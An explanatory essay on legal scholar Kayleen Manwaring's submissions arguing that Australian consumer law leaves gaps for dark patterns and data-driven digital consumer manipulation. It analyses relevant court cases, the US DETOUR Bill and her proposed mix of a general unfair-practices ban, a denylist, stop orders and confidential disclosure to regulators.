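# Kayleen Manwaring on dark patterns and an Australian ban on unfair trading practices

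## Manwaring's submissions and the conduct they address

Kayleen Manwaring is an associate professor of law at UNSW Sydney who studies how technological change affects contract and consumer law. Much of that work concerns online selling, including "dark patterns", which are website or app features that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, often against their interests. In 2022 and 2023, Manwaring argued to two government bodies that Australia's national consumer protection statute, the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), covers only some manipulative conduct. Parliament passed a ban on unfair trading practices on 2 July 2026.

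Manwaring's doctoral thesis, completed in 2019, is about processors inside ordinary things such as refrigerators, cars, fitness trackers and even hairbrushes. Manwaring argued that these devices would substantially increase sellers' opportunities to exploit the biases and weaknesses of individual customers. This earlier work helps explain why Manwaring worries about devices as well as web pages in the submissions.

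### The two submissions

During its Digital Platform Services Inquiry, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) published a discussion paper for the inquiry's fifth report. The ACCC asked what harms platforms cause consumers, whether the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) can adequately address those harms, which regulatory tools might help, and what to do about dark patterns. It also asked about access to data, app marketplaces and dispute resolution.

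Manwaring replied on 14 April 2022 with UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2022). The Allens Hub is a UNSW research centre on technology and law, but Manwaring alone signed the submission, as a researcher's view and not an institutional position. Manwaring did not address the competition questions. Manwaring agreed "wholeheartedly" with the ACCC's account of consumer harms, and said only "All platforms" when asked which platforms any new consumer protections should cover.

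The ACCC already accepted that the law had a gap. It had recommended a ban on unfair trading practices in 2019, and it did so again in the fifth report later in 2022. Manwaring added a doubt about whether a broadly worded ban would be enough by itself.

The Treasury, the Australian government's economic ministry, took the matter up after federal, state and territory consumer ministers agreed in September 2022 to consult the public. Its consultation paper, the Australian Treasury's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), came out in August 2023. The Treasury wanted to know whether it had described the problem correctly, how a law should define "unfair", and which of four options people preferred:

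1. Keep the law as it is.
2. Widen the existing ban on unconscionable conduct, so that courts must take unfairness into account.
3. Add a general prohibition on unfair trading practices, meaning a broad standard that courts apply to particular conduct.
4. Add a general prohibition together with a list of specific banned practices, as the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore had done.

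The Treasury did not say which option it preferred. It expected option 4 to protect consumers the most, but thought it might also be the most expensive for businesses to adjust to. It left financial services for a separate process, and it counted small businesses among the "consumers" a ban might protect.

Manwaring's answer was submitted on 29 November 2023, the closing date, as part of UNSW Allens Hub's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023). Manwaring, May Fong Cheong of UNSW and Mark Brady of Charles Darwin University answered under their own names in this document, which opens with a warning that not every researcher agrees with every response. Manwaring supported option 4. Cheong wrote the long passages recommending the European Union's test of unfairness. Manwaring and Brady wrote one answer together, on civil penalties. Anyone who quotes the submission for Manwaring's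 views therefore has to check whose name is above the passage.

### What the ACL already forbids

Three sets of rules in the ACL matter most here. Section 18 forbids business conduct that misleads or deceives people, or is likely to, even unintentionally, and section 29 forbids particular false or misleading representations about goods and services, such as about their price. Sections 20 to 22 forbid unconscionable conduct, which is so far outside accepted standards of commercial conscience that a court will condemn it as harsh or oppressive. Sections 23 to 25 deal with unfair terms in standard form contracts. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties, goes beyond what the business reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would cause the other party detriment.

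The ACL also has narrow bans on specific practices such as pyramid schemes and bait advertising. Manwaring approves of parts of the ACL, and the 2022 submission lists the rules on misleading conduct among the law's strengths. The law is less effective against sellers who do not lie.

### Digital consumer manipulation

Manwaring calls the conduct at the centre of this research "digital consumer manipulation". The definition comes from the thesis, and Manwaring repeats it in both submissions. Conduct must meet all four elements of the definition.

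The first element is "personalised consumer data collected, processed and/or disseminated by digital technologies". A shop that puts chocolate beside the till exploits impulse without knowing anything about the person in the queue. Manwaring told the ACCC that connected devices make this element much easier to satisfy, because they gather more data, and more intimate data, and also give sellers a way to reach the same person. Companies that trade in personal data add to the supply. Some targeting tools can also single out a very small group of consumers without identifying anyone in it.

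The second element is insight from behavioural research, meaning knowledge of how people actually decide, including how they decide badly. For example, most people leave a default setting alone to spare themselves a complicated choice, and a business that knows this can tick the box in advance. Manwaring's submission to the ACCC describes companies running large numbers of experiments on how consumers respond to what they see online, and keeping the details confidential. The secrecy makes the claim hard to check. In an interview from about 2018, UNSW BusinessThink's *Sitting target*, Manwaring conceded that there was little information about what companies were doing day to day, and argued by analogy. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had used data from people's Facebook profiles to try to influence voters in the 2016 US presidential election. If firms do this to affect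 elections, Manwaring reasoned, it is "no great leap" to accept that they do it to sell things. The inference is plausible, but it does not show how widespread the practice is.

The third element, exploitation, is the main thing that separates manipulation from ordinary targeting. The data and the research must serve "to exploit consumers' cognitive biases, emotions and/or individual vulnerabilities". Jake An, a marketing researcher whom UNSW BusinessThink interviewed for the same article, cited a meta-analysis of 114 papers that found targeted advertising had a large effect on consumer behaviour. But An added that targeting can help consumers by matching them with products they already prefer, and that they often respond well to it. A large effect on sales therefore does not prove manipulation. Manwaring is concerned with customers who act against their own interests and can't tell why.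 Manwaring wrote in 2022 that such a customer will ask "why did I do something so irrational or so harmful?" and blame nobody else.

Finally, the purpose has to be commercial benefit. This keeps the definition within consumer law. Cambridge Analytica's work on voters would fall outside it, and so would a health department's use of the same techniques to get people vaccinated.

### How dark patterns differ

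The ACCC and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both define dark patterns by the design of the user interface. The ACCC describes them as interface elements that make it difficult for people to express their actual preferences, or that nudge them towards actions that may not be in their best interests. The OECD's categories, which the Australian Treasury reproduced, better show the range of designs. Some force people to hand over extra information before they can use a service. Others hide costs, nag with repeated requests, or obstruct anyone who tries to leave. Some display the activity of other customers, or put pressure on the buyer with countdown timers and "low stock" notices. "Confirmshaming" makes customers click on an embarrassing statement to refuse, such as one saying they want to lose their benefits.

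Dark patterns don't require personal data. A website that puts every customer through the same confusing series of cancellation screens is using a dark pattern, but this isn't digital consumer manipulation. Digital consumer manipulation can also occur without a dark pattern, at least in principle. A connected device could use what it has recorded about its owner to time an offer, then deliver it as a plain sentence from a loudspeaker, with no screen or unusual design. Plenty of conduct is both, such as a countdown timer that a shop shows only to customers whose history suggests that they panic.

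Manwaring does not always distinguish dark patterns from digital consumer manipulation. The 2022 submission refers to "dark patterns or other 'digital consumer manipulation' techniques", as if dark patterns were a type of digital consumer manipulation. Read strictly, the definition does not support that. The difference matters for lawmakers because a law about interface design would miss manipulation that doesn't depend on an interface, such as the loudspeaker, and a law about personal data would miss dark patterns that use none, such as the maze.

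There is some Australian evidence of how common dark patterns are. In June 2022 the Consumer Policy Research Centre, a consumer research and advocacy body, published a survey of consumers and a randomised sweep of websites and apps. The Conversation reported that 83% of the Australians surveyed had experienced one or more negative consequences of dark patterns, and that 89% had been asked for more personal information than the product or service needed. Among people aged 18 to 28, a third had spent more than they intended and 39% had accidentally signed up to something. Examples from the sweep included a major retailer that added a $160 care plan to the purchase of a $1,059 washing machine.

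The 83% figure depends on what people remembered and were willing to attribute to a website's design, and "negative consequences" includes feeling manipulated as well as losing money. Twelve per cent of the younger group had bought something by accident, which is probably closer to what most people would call harm. The 83% figure also covers dark patterns generally, so it doesn't measure how often sellers use personal data in the way Manwaring describes. The Consumer Policy Research Centre returned to the subject in *Made to Manipulate* (2025), but that project drew on interviews with more than 70 experts across seven countries. Manwaring is a member of the centre's research committee, according to her UNSW staff profile, *Associate Professor Kayleen Manwaring*.

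### Ordinary persuasion

Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and Manwaring does not want to outlaw that. Her response to the Treasury describes very broad bans on digital consumer manipulation as "both unrealistic and likely unwarranted", because the interests of businesses and the wider economy also matter. The Treasury had also noted that the European test, based on whether a practice distorts the consumer's behaviour, could leave people unsure where legitimate persuasion stops.

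Australian law already limits the hours at which door-to-door salespeople may call and gives customers ten days to change their mind. Manwaring cites these rules as a precedent because Parliament accepted that a stranger on the doorstep puts people in a poor position to decide, even if they agree to buy.

Manwaring mostly asks where the line should run online and does not answer. In the Treasury submission, Manwaring asks whether consumers are harmed most by being charged different prices based on their data, by sellers finding and targeting known vulnerabilities, or by sellers trying to create new ones. Manwaring also asks whether society agrees that sellers should leave some cognitive biases alone, "while others are fair game for advertisers". That question is hard because nearly all advertising plays on some bias, and Manwaring does not list any that should be off limits.

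Manwaring argues more firmly that the most urgent questions concern attempts to manipulate vulnerable and disadvantaged people: children, the elderly, people with disabilities, mental health issues or addictions, and people with low incomes or little education. This priority is sensible for a regulator with limited money, but it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If personal data lets a seller find when an otherwise capable adult is tired, lonely or hungry, then vulnerability depends partly on timing, which a list of groups will not capture.

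### The lawsuits against Meta

Manwaring's example of harm to children in the answer to the Treasury was a set of American lawsuits. Three weeks earlier, on 9 November 2023, Manwaring and Siddharth Narrain, a law lecturer at the University of Adelaide, had written about them in *41 US states are suing Meta for getting teens hooked*, an article in The Conversation. The states accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of harvesting young users' data, building features that promote compulsive use, and misleading the public about the effects. Those features included "infinite scroll", a stream of posts with no natural end, and the software that recommends content. The states alleged that this software periodically showed young users harmful material, including posts about eating disorders.

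Manwaring and Narrain asked what would follow if Meta had done the same to Australians. Proof that Meta had misled Australian users could support an action under the ACL, and courts had already imposed A$60 million in penalties on Google for false or misleading representations. But they thought platforms were in a stronger position where the conduct "is merely 'manipulative' or 'unfair'". Infinite scroll can keep a user on a platform for hours without leading them to believe anything false, and they thought it was unlikely to count as misleading.

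The states' case went to trial in August 2026. According to OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial* (2026), the states pointed to more than 100 potentially deceptive statements by people at Meta. A good part of their case therefore concerns what the company said, and a win on that ground would not settle whether the design itself was unlawful. In Australia, a proposed class action against Meta will rely on alleged breaches of the ACL and will challenge the design more directly. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Fight back has begun*, one question in that case is whether Meta had reason to know that its design substantially impaired users' ability to stop.

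### Three test cases

Meta's products mix many kinds of conduct together. Three simpler cases pull them apart.

In the first, a customer can start a subscription with one click but must go through a long series of screens to cancel it. Nothing on the screens is false, everyone sees the same ones, and the seller uses no personal data. There were similar cases in the 2022 sweep. Cancelling Amazon Music Unlimited took more than five screens, and eBay Plus required four further steps after the customer had selected "cancel membership".

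In the second, an online shop truthfully displays the message "only two left" beside a pair of shoes. The OECD's urgency category includes real limits as well as fake ones, so the message can count as a dark pattern even though it is true and useful to somebody who wants the shoes. Britain's competition regulator acted against hotel booking sites in 2019, partly because they gave a false impression of how popular a room was. That complaint would be much harder to make if the impression were accurate.

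The third case is hypothetical. A connected device detects that its wearer's blood sugar is low, and a seller times an offer of food for that moment because it has found from its research that people in this state buy more and compare less. The offer is honest and the price is normal. Manwaring does not give this example, but its parts come from the 2022 submission, which lists blood sugar levels, time of day, location and the presence of particular people among the things a device might act on. The case has all four elements of digital consumer manipulation, yet it may involve no dark pattern. The wearer might regret the purchase an hour later or, if they have diabetes, might be glad of the prompt.

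## Why Manwaring says existing Australian law falls short

Manwaring's argument has four steps. First, digital consumer manipulation can defeat the aims of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL). Second, the ACL's provisions reach only some of this manipulation. Third, judges could extend those provisions case by case, but this gives businesses and consumers little guidance in advance and strains doctrines developed in other settings. Fourth, sellers keep their methods secret, so their customers blame themselves and have no reason to complain. Most of the dispute is about the second step, which is also the one Manwaring supports least in the two submissions.

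### The aims of the ACL

In the 2019 thesis, *Surfing the third wave of computing*, Manwaring accepts that existing rules often cover new conduct well enough, so lawyers should check those rules and their goals before assuming that new technology needs new law. A legal problem arises when technology enables something that conflicts with those goals and the rules do not stop it. Manwaring calls this a "disconnection" between law and technology, and discusses how to deal with it in a separate article, *Kickstarting Reconnection*.

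In the 2023 UNSW Allens Hub submission, Manwaring names three goals that manipulation could defeat: protecting people from unfair practices, meeting the needs of the most vulnerable or disadvantaged, and keeping consumers' choices informed and autonomous. Manwaring cites the explanatory memorandum to the 2010 bill on the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) for the first two, and United Nations consumer guidelines and a book chapter by legal scholar Natali Helberger for the third.

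Manipulation harms autonomy in a way that ordinary sharp practice does not, because it can lead shoppers to decide badly even when they know a product's price and quality. For example, a seller might time an offer for eleven at night because its data shows that a particular shopper buys carelessly when tired. In *Will emerging information technologies outpace consumer protection law?* (*Competition & Consumer Law Journal*, 2018), Manwaring added that manipulation can limit competition, violate privacy and compromise personal dignity.

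Manwaring wrote only that manipulation "could potentially" have such effects. In that modest form the claim is hard to dispute.

### What the provisions catch and miss

In the 2022 UNSW Allens Hub submission, Manwaring told the ACCC that the ACL was "currently inadequate" to deal with all of the harms that the ACCC had described, though Manwaring thought it dealt with some of them well. Besides sections 18 and 29, Manwaring pointed to a bill on unfair contract terms, then before Parliament, that could address several of the harms if it passed unchanged. A ban on using such terms has applied since 9 November 2023. Manwaring also acknowledged that Australian law sometimes protected people who had nominally consented.

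Manwaring says in both submissions that the ACL falls short, but refers to the 2018 article and the thesis for the proof instead of showing section by section what the ACL misses. In the article and the thesis, Manwaring tested the ACL's main provisions against manipulation through connected devices. Officials who read only the submissions had to take the result on trust. The research also predates two important court decisions on unconscionable conduct, from 2021 and 2024.

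The submissions do not list the gaps provision by provision, but the ACCC later did so in *Unfair trading practices* (2024), its response to a second Treasury consultation. According to the ACCC, section 18 misses conduct that distorts people's choices without misleading them, for instance by confusing them. The rules on unfair terms do not cover the way a business gets a customer to agree, or its unfair use of a term that looks reasonable on paper. The bans on specific practices each have their own elements to prove, and some concern practices that are now rare.

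That leaves only the prohibition on unconscionable conduct to cover what the other provisions miss. The ACCC thinks its threshold is too high for it to do this, but Manwaring has a different objection.

### Leaving it to judges

The bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct are technology-neutral: they name no particular technology, so judges have to work out how they apply to each new kind of conduct. Manwaring understands why lawmakers like this approach. It is conceptually easier than writing special rules for a new technology, it suits a common law system, and it does not single out any industry. Manwaring calls judicial interpretation essential if the law is to keep up, and objects only to relying on it alone.

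One problem is that a company designing a new sales technique needs to know beforehand whether it is lawful, but a court will decide only afterwards, if somebody sues. Manwaring says this lack of guidance has been a particular problem with unconscionable conduct, and at least one High Court judge seems to agree. In a 2024 judgment excerpted in barnoldlaw's *Birds and unconscionability* (2024), Justice Edelman repeated a remark that the concept is no more useful than the category of "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. His example was a trader who sold goods on credit, at up to three times their market value, to Aboriginal customers who could not read or count. Three High Court judges thought this unconscionable and four did not. Given that disagreement, a web designer has little hope of predicting how a court would rule on a cancellation page.

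Manwaring also warns that if judges keep extending old doctrines to settings that nobody had in mind, they may stretch them "beyond manageability or sense" and weaken them. Manwaring calls the ACL's provisions on unconscionable conduct the "greatest example" of this in Australian consumer law.

This has some merit. The traditional doctrine of unconscionable conduct concerned one person taking advantage of another's special disadvantage, and section 20 still works that way. Section 21 is wider and covers conduct that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances". In 2021 the Full Federal Court widened the gap between the two sections. Mondaq's *Competition and consumer law update* (2021) reports that the court held, in a case against a company called Quantum, that conduct can be unconscionable under the ACL even if it exploits no disadvantage or vulnerability. The High Court has not yet clarified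 the point, according to JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight*.

The submissions do not explain what harm this stretching has done, beyond a reference to "various problems". Manwaring's complaints are also in slight tension. One is that the law on unconscionable conduct covers too little, and another is that judges may stretch it too far. Both can be true, since a judge may have to choose between leaving bad conduct alone and stretching the rule to cover it, but a decision that supports one complaint tends to weaken the other.

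Cheong objected in the 2023 submission that courts require a high level of moral wrongdoing. This objection is closer to the ACCC's than to Manwaring's.

### The Captain Cook College case

In August 2024, nine months after Manwaring's second submission, the High Court of Australia showed in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* that section 21 can apply to a whole business system.

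Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses. The Commonwealth paid the college the fees, and the student then owed the Commonwealth that amount plus a 20% loan fee. In September 2015, with its market share falling, the college removed two safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not know that they were enrolled. One was to withdraw students who never took part and could not be reached. The college knew that without these safeguards more unsuitable students would enrol and stay enrolled until the fees became payable. The High Court held that this conduct was unconscionable. As Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains, the ACCC did not need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to come to harm.

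Parts of the reasoning could apply to a website almost unchanged. barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reprints passages from Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who approved the trial judge's approach. The trial judge assessed the system as a whole and found that the absence of dishonesty did not excuse it. The trial judge also reasoned that people who do not know they can withdraw face a barrier to withdrawing.

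In *Digital Platform Services*, an article from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Gray (2026) warned companies that platforms now seem to be at risk of such claims if they exploit consumers' dependency or make it unreasonably hard to leave. Gray also noted that Australian courts had not yet directly addressed addictive design.

So section 21 probably covers more manipulation than it seemed to when Manwaring did the research, but the standard is still high. Gageler and Jagot wrote that a court should condemn only conduct that is "offensive to conscience", and the trial judge had reasoned that a provision carrying penalties should not be read too loosely. Justice Steward, in a separate judgment, thought unconscionable conduct still requires "moral obloquy", or serious moral blame. The facts were also extreme, because students took on significant debts for no benefit. Government guidelines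 for the loan scheme already forbade barriers to withdrawal, while no such guidelines apply to a music subscription.

The decision does little to address Manwaring's concern about advance guidance. Section 22 lists matters that a court may consider, and the college argued that the trial judge should have addressed them all. Gageler and Jagot disagreed, saying that a judge has to weigh only the relevant ones. This is sensible, but it means that a business can't use the list as a checklist. The college changed its process in September 2015, and the High Court gave its final ruling nearly nine years later.

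### Secrecy and self-blame

A good law does little if nobody knows that a seller has broken it. Manwaring argues that sellers have reason to hide manipulation from their customers, because disclosure may make the techniques less effective and damage the company's reputation. Manwaring adds that few companies will willingly reveal that they employ behavioural psychologists, or what those psychologists do. The customer is left with what feels like ordinary buyer's remorse. Manwaring warns that more personal profiling and more connected devices could produce "a mass inability to know our own minds".

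It would follow that regulators and courts see too few cases, because customers who feel foolish are unlikely to complain to the ACCC. When a general rule depends on judges to develop it, they need disputes to rule on. Manwaring does not spell out this link, but it strengthens the argument about judges.

The argument is stronger for personalised manipulation than for dark patterns in general. People who have to click through six screens to cancel a subscription know that something is wrong, and most Australians in the Consumer Policy Research Centre's 2022 survey reported a bad experience with online design. But a customer who is targeted with an offer at a weak moment sees the offer and not the targeting.

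This argument has two weaknesses, though. Manwaring suggests that companies stay quiet because disclosure may stop their tactics from working, but also quotes the media researchers Anthony Nadler and Lee McGuigan, who doubt that awareness would have that effect. If they are right, companies have less to lose from disclosure, and fear for their reputation has to explain most of the secrecy. The larger weakness is that silence doesn't show whether manipulation is happening, because customers would also not complain if sellers were not manipulating them.

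### The test cases under the current law

Current Australian law does not specifically ban dark patterns, as Bird & Bird's *Shedding Light on Dark Patterns* explains, so a design is unlawful only if it breaches an existing provision. Manwaring has not applied the ACL to the three test cases, so the results below, except those attributed to Manwaring, are inferences from the provisions and decisions that apply until July 2027.

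The subscription with a long cancellation process is probably lawful. Nothing on the screens is false, so section 18 does not apply unless the seller has suggested that cancelling is easy. The ACCC's subscription cases have mostly depended on what businesses told customers or failed to tell them. In September 2023, it sued the dating service eHarmony for allegedly misleading people about prices, renewals and their ability to cancel. The rules on unfair terms don't help much either, since a term that lets customers cancel online is fair on its face.

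Unconscionable conduct is the best remaining argument. If internal records showed that the seller added screens because it had found in tests that they made people give up on cancelling, a court might compare the seller to Captain Cook College. But these customers know that they have subscribed, and they lose only a monthly fee. A court could easily find the conduct unfair but not unconscionable.

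A shop that tells customers it has only two pairs of shoes left does not break the law if the message is true in the sense a customer would understand. In 2020 the Federal Court ordered the ticket resale site Viagogo to pay A$7 million for several misrepresentations. One was a claim that less than 1% of tickets remained, when Viagogo was counting only the tickets on its own site. Allowing accurate scarcity messages seems right, and counting them as dark patterns that the law has missed would overstate the gap.

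The offer timed to low blood sugar is closest to Manwaring's main concern. The price and description are honest, so a claim under section 18 would have to rely on what the seller left out. According to the ACCC, silence alone is unlikely to be misleading unless people could reasonably expect to be told. Someone wearing a health device might well expect to be told that a food seller is using the readings, and the claim would be stronger if the privacy policy had ruled this out. But the seller could probably avoid such a claim by disclosing the practice, and then keep timing its offers the same way.

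Unconscionable conduct would be difficult to show when the wearer paid a normal price for something to eat. Manwaring argues more generally that the law on unconscionable conduct is inadequate where sellers try to manipulate vulnerable people. That is a little surprising, because the traditional doctrine exists to protect people at a special disadvantage, and a court might accept that this includes a diabetic wearer with low blood sugar. But if software chose when to make the offer, it may be that nobody at the company knew about the wearer's condition, which could make the claim harder to prove.

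### Whether there is a gap

Business groups were not persuaded that Australia needed a new ban. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, complained in the second consultation that the Treasury still had not produced a comprehensive "gap analysis". *Unfair Trading Practices* (2024), another response to that consultation, refers to lists of overlaps with existing law that the Business Council and the Law Council of Australia had already drawn up. The Treasury's 2023 paper had a section on the limits of existing protections, so the objection is to how thorough it was. Manwaring's submissions do not provide the comprehensive analysis the Business Council wanted.

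The ACCC's list fills part of this gap, and its best evidence comes from cases that the ACCC lost. The ACCC alleged that the health insurer Medibank had reduced its cover without telling members, who then faced unexpected bills. In 2018 Justice Beach concluded that Medibank had acted harshly and unfairly, but that this was "not enough to establish statutory unconscionability". In 2023 the ACCC lost a similar argument against Mazda. The trial judge had found that Mazda gave the owners of seriously faulty cars the "run-around" and appalling service, but the appeal court still did not think this unconscionable. It did uphold findings that Mazda had made false or misleading representations.

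These cases show that a business can treat people badly without acting unconscionably. The Medibank decision carries less weight now because it came before the Quantum case, but the Mazda decision came after it. Both support the claim that Australian law does not cover some unfair conduct. But neither involved personal data or a manipulative website, so Manwaring's narrower claim about digital manipulation still depends on the 2018 and 2019 research.

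The ACCC also says it has dropped investigations into conduct it considered seriously harmful, because the conduct was unlikely to breach any provision. This would be stronger evidence if the ACCC had said how many investigations it dropped or what the businesses had done. The ACCC is also asking for a wider law that it would itself enforce, though it did not support every proposal. It told the Treasury that a specific ban on raising prices during a purchase was unnecessary, because existing law probably covered it.

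It also warned that academics and advocates often use the label "dark patterns" for conduct that is already unlawful. Its own examples are open to the same criticism. For instance, it describes a cross that opens an advertisement instead of closing a window as under-regulated or unregulated. Maddocks' *Regulating the web* treats trick questions and misdirection that obscure the cost of a product as misleading conduct under existing law, and a false cross could plausibly be treated the same way.

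The Internet Association of Australia, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet providers, made a more detailed case against a general ban in December 2024. It was not convinced that existing law failed to deal with many of the Treasury's examples, and it wanted to leave problems with personal data to privacy law. It preferred lowering the threshold for unconscionable conduct or adding to the matters that courts consider, such as the use of dark patterns that cause substantial injury. Parliament could then ban particular practices where necessary.

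But lowering the threshold only makes sense if the present one lets some bad conduct through, so the association has partly conceded the gap. Adding dark patterns to the section 22 list would change less, because the court would still have to decide whether the conduct offended conscience. The proposal would also rely more heavily on an already strained doctrine, which Manwaring warns against.

The association also argued that foreign bans on unfair trading closely resemble existing Australian law. It matched the European Union's rules on misleading and aggressive practices to provisions of the ACL. But it left out Article 5 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which contains the general ban on unfair practices and had no Australian equivalent.

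Finally, the association blamed weak enforcement more than the wording of the law. Manwaring partly agrees, and has told the Treasury that a new ban would need a well-resourced and "activist" regulator. More resources might help the ACCC find manipulation that companies have hidden, but they would not have helped with the investigations it dropped because the conduct was probably lawful.

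## The reforms Manwaring proposed

Manwaring thinks a law against such conduct can be too broad to give much advance guidance, or so specific that it goes out of date when sellers find new methods. In the 2022 UNSW Allens Hub submission, Manwaring calls this "the too general/too specific problem". There is also a "timing problem", because a detailed rule stays useful only if somebody can change it quickly.

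### The DETOUR Bill

Manwaring's example of a rule that is too specific is the US Congress' *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021), known as the DETOUR Bill, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in December 2021. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period from designing a "user interface" that impaired people's autonomy, decision-making or choice in order to obtain their consent or data. Other provisions dealt with designs that encourage compulsive use by children, and with psychological experiments on users who had not agreed to take part. Congress never passed the bill, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act*, an entry in a database of technology laws, lists a 2023 version as defunct too.

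Manwaring thought the wording about interfaces might suit website menus but miss connected devices and manipulation that depends on several companies and interfaces. The bill does not define "user interface", so a court could perhaps read the term to cover a loudspeaker, but it would be much harder to read it to cover the timing of an offer.

The DETOUR Bill's main ban is also limited to designs that obtain consent or user data. Manwaring quotes this limit but does not discuss it. The ban would not stop a countdown timer that hurries somebody into buying shoes. Countdown timers were not new in 2021, so the bill is a better example of narrow drafting than of a law that technology has overtaken.

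### The four-part package

Manwaring's solution is to combine a general rule with specific ones, and to give regulators the means to keep the specific ones current. Both submissions propose the same four parts:

1. A general prohibition on unfair conduct, supported by a denylist of specific practices.
2. Stop-and-review powers, which let a regulator halt a practice while it examines it, and a power for regulators to change the denylist themselves.
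3. Funded technology assessment panels.
4. Compulsory disclosure of corporate practices.

Manwaring cites two models for the denylist. The first, Annex I of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, so nobody has to prove that a listed practice affected consumers' decisions. The second, section 25 of the ACL, only gives examples of contract terms that may be unfair, so a court still has to apply the general test to each one. Business groups call this second kind of list a "grey list". Manwaring does not choose between the models, although the choice determines how much certainty a business gets.

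Annex I also has the fault Manwaring wants to avoid, because the EU can change it only by revising the Directive. Under Manwaring's proposal, a regulator could add a practice to the Australian list by making a rule.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed something similar, a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Directive. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the Commission could then add deceptive designs to the blacklist itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcomed this power and wanted it to cover the whole list, including offline practices. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over how much lawmaking power the EU's legislature may delegate. Australia would face a similar question, since a new entry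 could expose companies to large penalties. Manwaring's submissions do not address whether Parliament could overturn an entry.

Manwaring models the stop-and-review power on section 739 of the Corporations Act 2001, which allows the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) to issue stop orders on fundraising. A company that offers shares to the public usually has to lodge a document with ASIC first, so ASIC can see what it might need to stop. But businesses don't lodge their cancellation pages with a consumer regulator, which could use a stop power against hidden manipulation only if it had some other way of finding out about it, so the package also needs compulsory disclosure.

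The panels would help regulators understand what companies disclose, or would review new uses of technology and data themselves. In the 2023 UNSW Allens Hub submission, Manwaring pointed to a House of Lords committee's March 2019 recommendation for a UK "Digital Authority", which would have looked for emerging risks, identified gaps in regulators' powers and supplied regulators with expert investigators. Manwaring noted that Australia had no such central body, only organisations that did parts of the work when commissioned. Manwaring also compared the idea to the US Office of Technology Assessment. A recommendation and an agency that no longer exists are fairly weak precedents, which suggests that the proposal's call for the panels to be funded is important.

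### Disclosure to a regulator

The DETOUR Bill would have required large services to tell users, at least every 90 days, the general purpose of any behavioural research that involved their data. They would also have had to tell the public about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Manwaring called this a "powerful provision" but doubted that consumers would have the knowledge or power to act on what they read, or that they could avoid harm just by learning what kind of research a company did. A notice that a shop "tests how page layouts affect purchases" would not help a customer looking at one of those layouts.

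Manwaring proposes that companies disclose much more, but to a regulator or another expert agency rather than the public. They would have to report how they use personal data, what they infer from it, and the specific results of behavioural research that they carry out, commission or use. The agency would keep the reports confidential and could investigate whether the companies' conduct was appropriate. Confidentiality answers the objection that disclosure would give away trade secrets. It also keeps other sellers from learning effective manipulative techniques from the reports, a benefit that Manwaring does not mention.

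However, confidentiality would make it hard for the public to tell whether a regulator had found nothing wrong or had not looked very hard.

Large companies run so many experiments that a regulator could also receive thousands of reports about changes as minor as the colour of a button. The DETOUR Bill addressed part of this problem by allowing exemptions for trivial changes in layout, style or text. Manwaring's submissions do not set a threshold for reporting or specify the consequences for a company that leaves something out.

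### One practice from start to finish

The test case of the food seller and the wearer with low blood sugar shows how the parts of the proposal could combine, although Manwaring does not work through an example.

The seller would first have to tell the regulator about the practice, the readings it uses and the results of its tests. A technology assessment panel would look at whether the effect is real and how many people it reaches. It might also ask whether some wearers find the prompts useful. Meanwhile, the regulator could order the seller to stop the practice.

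After the review, the regulator might let the offers resume, perhaps only for wearers who had asked for them. Or it might add a denylist entry that bans sellers from timing offers by health readings that indicate impaired judgement. Other companies would then know the practice was banned without waiting years for a court case. If one of them switched from timing offers by blood sugar to timing them by signs of loneliness in a customer's messages, the new entry would not apply, but the general prohibition still might, and the regulator could add another entry.

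Presumably, only the general prohibition would apply to the original seller's earlier offers, because the entry did not exist when the seller made them.

This process depends heavily on the first step, because if the seller keeps quiet, the regulator has to rely on complaints from customers who do not know what happened to them. Manwaring would give the panels power to compel disclosure from individual companies, but this helps only when a panel already has some idea which company to ask.

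### The supporting proposals

Several of Manwaring's other proposals would make manipulation harder. In 2022, Manwaring proposed legislation to encourage data minimisation, so that platforms collect and keep less personal data. Companies would also be strictly liable for data breaches, with penalties based on the amount of data they held or the number of people harmed. Manwaring justified this mainly as protection for privacy, but sellers would also have less data to use for personalisation. These measures would not address dark patterns that are the same for everyone, such as a confusing cancellation process.

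Manwaring asked in both submissions whether commercial experiments on consumers should go through the same ethics review as university research on human subjects. The DETOUR Bill would have required each large service to set up its own review board. Manwaring worried that boards paid for by the companies they oversee would end up "ethics-washing". But universities usually appoint their own ethics committees too, so copying university procedures would not remove the conflict of interest.

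Manwaring also supported the ACCC's recommendation for an independent ombudsman, who would be cheaper and quicker for an individual than a court. Manwaring wanted to ban contract clauses that force customers into arbitration or a foreign court, and to require app marketplaces to remove exploitative apps when the ACCC or a fair trading agency told them to.

Competitors would also be able to sue. Manwaring says their lawsuits have given "significant impetus" to the enforcement of section 18. This proposal suits hidden manipulation particularly well, because a rival may recognise a tactic that customers cannot see. It works less well if the rival is using the same tactic.

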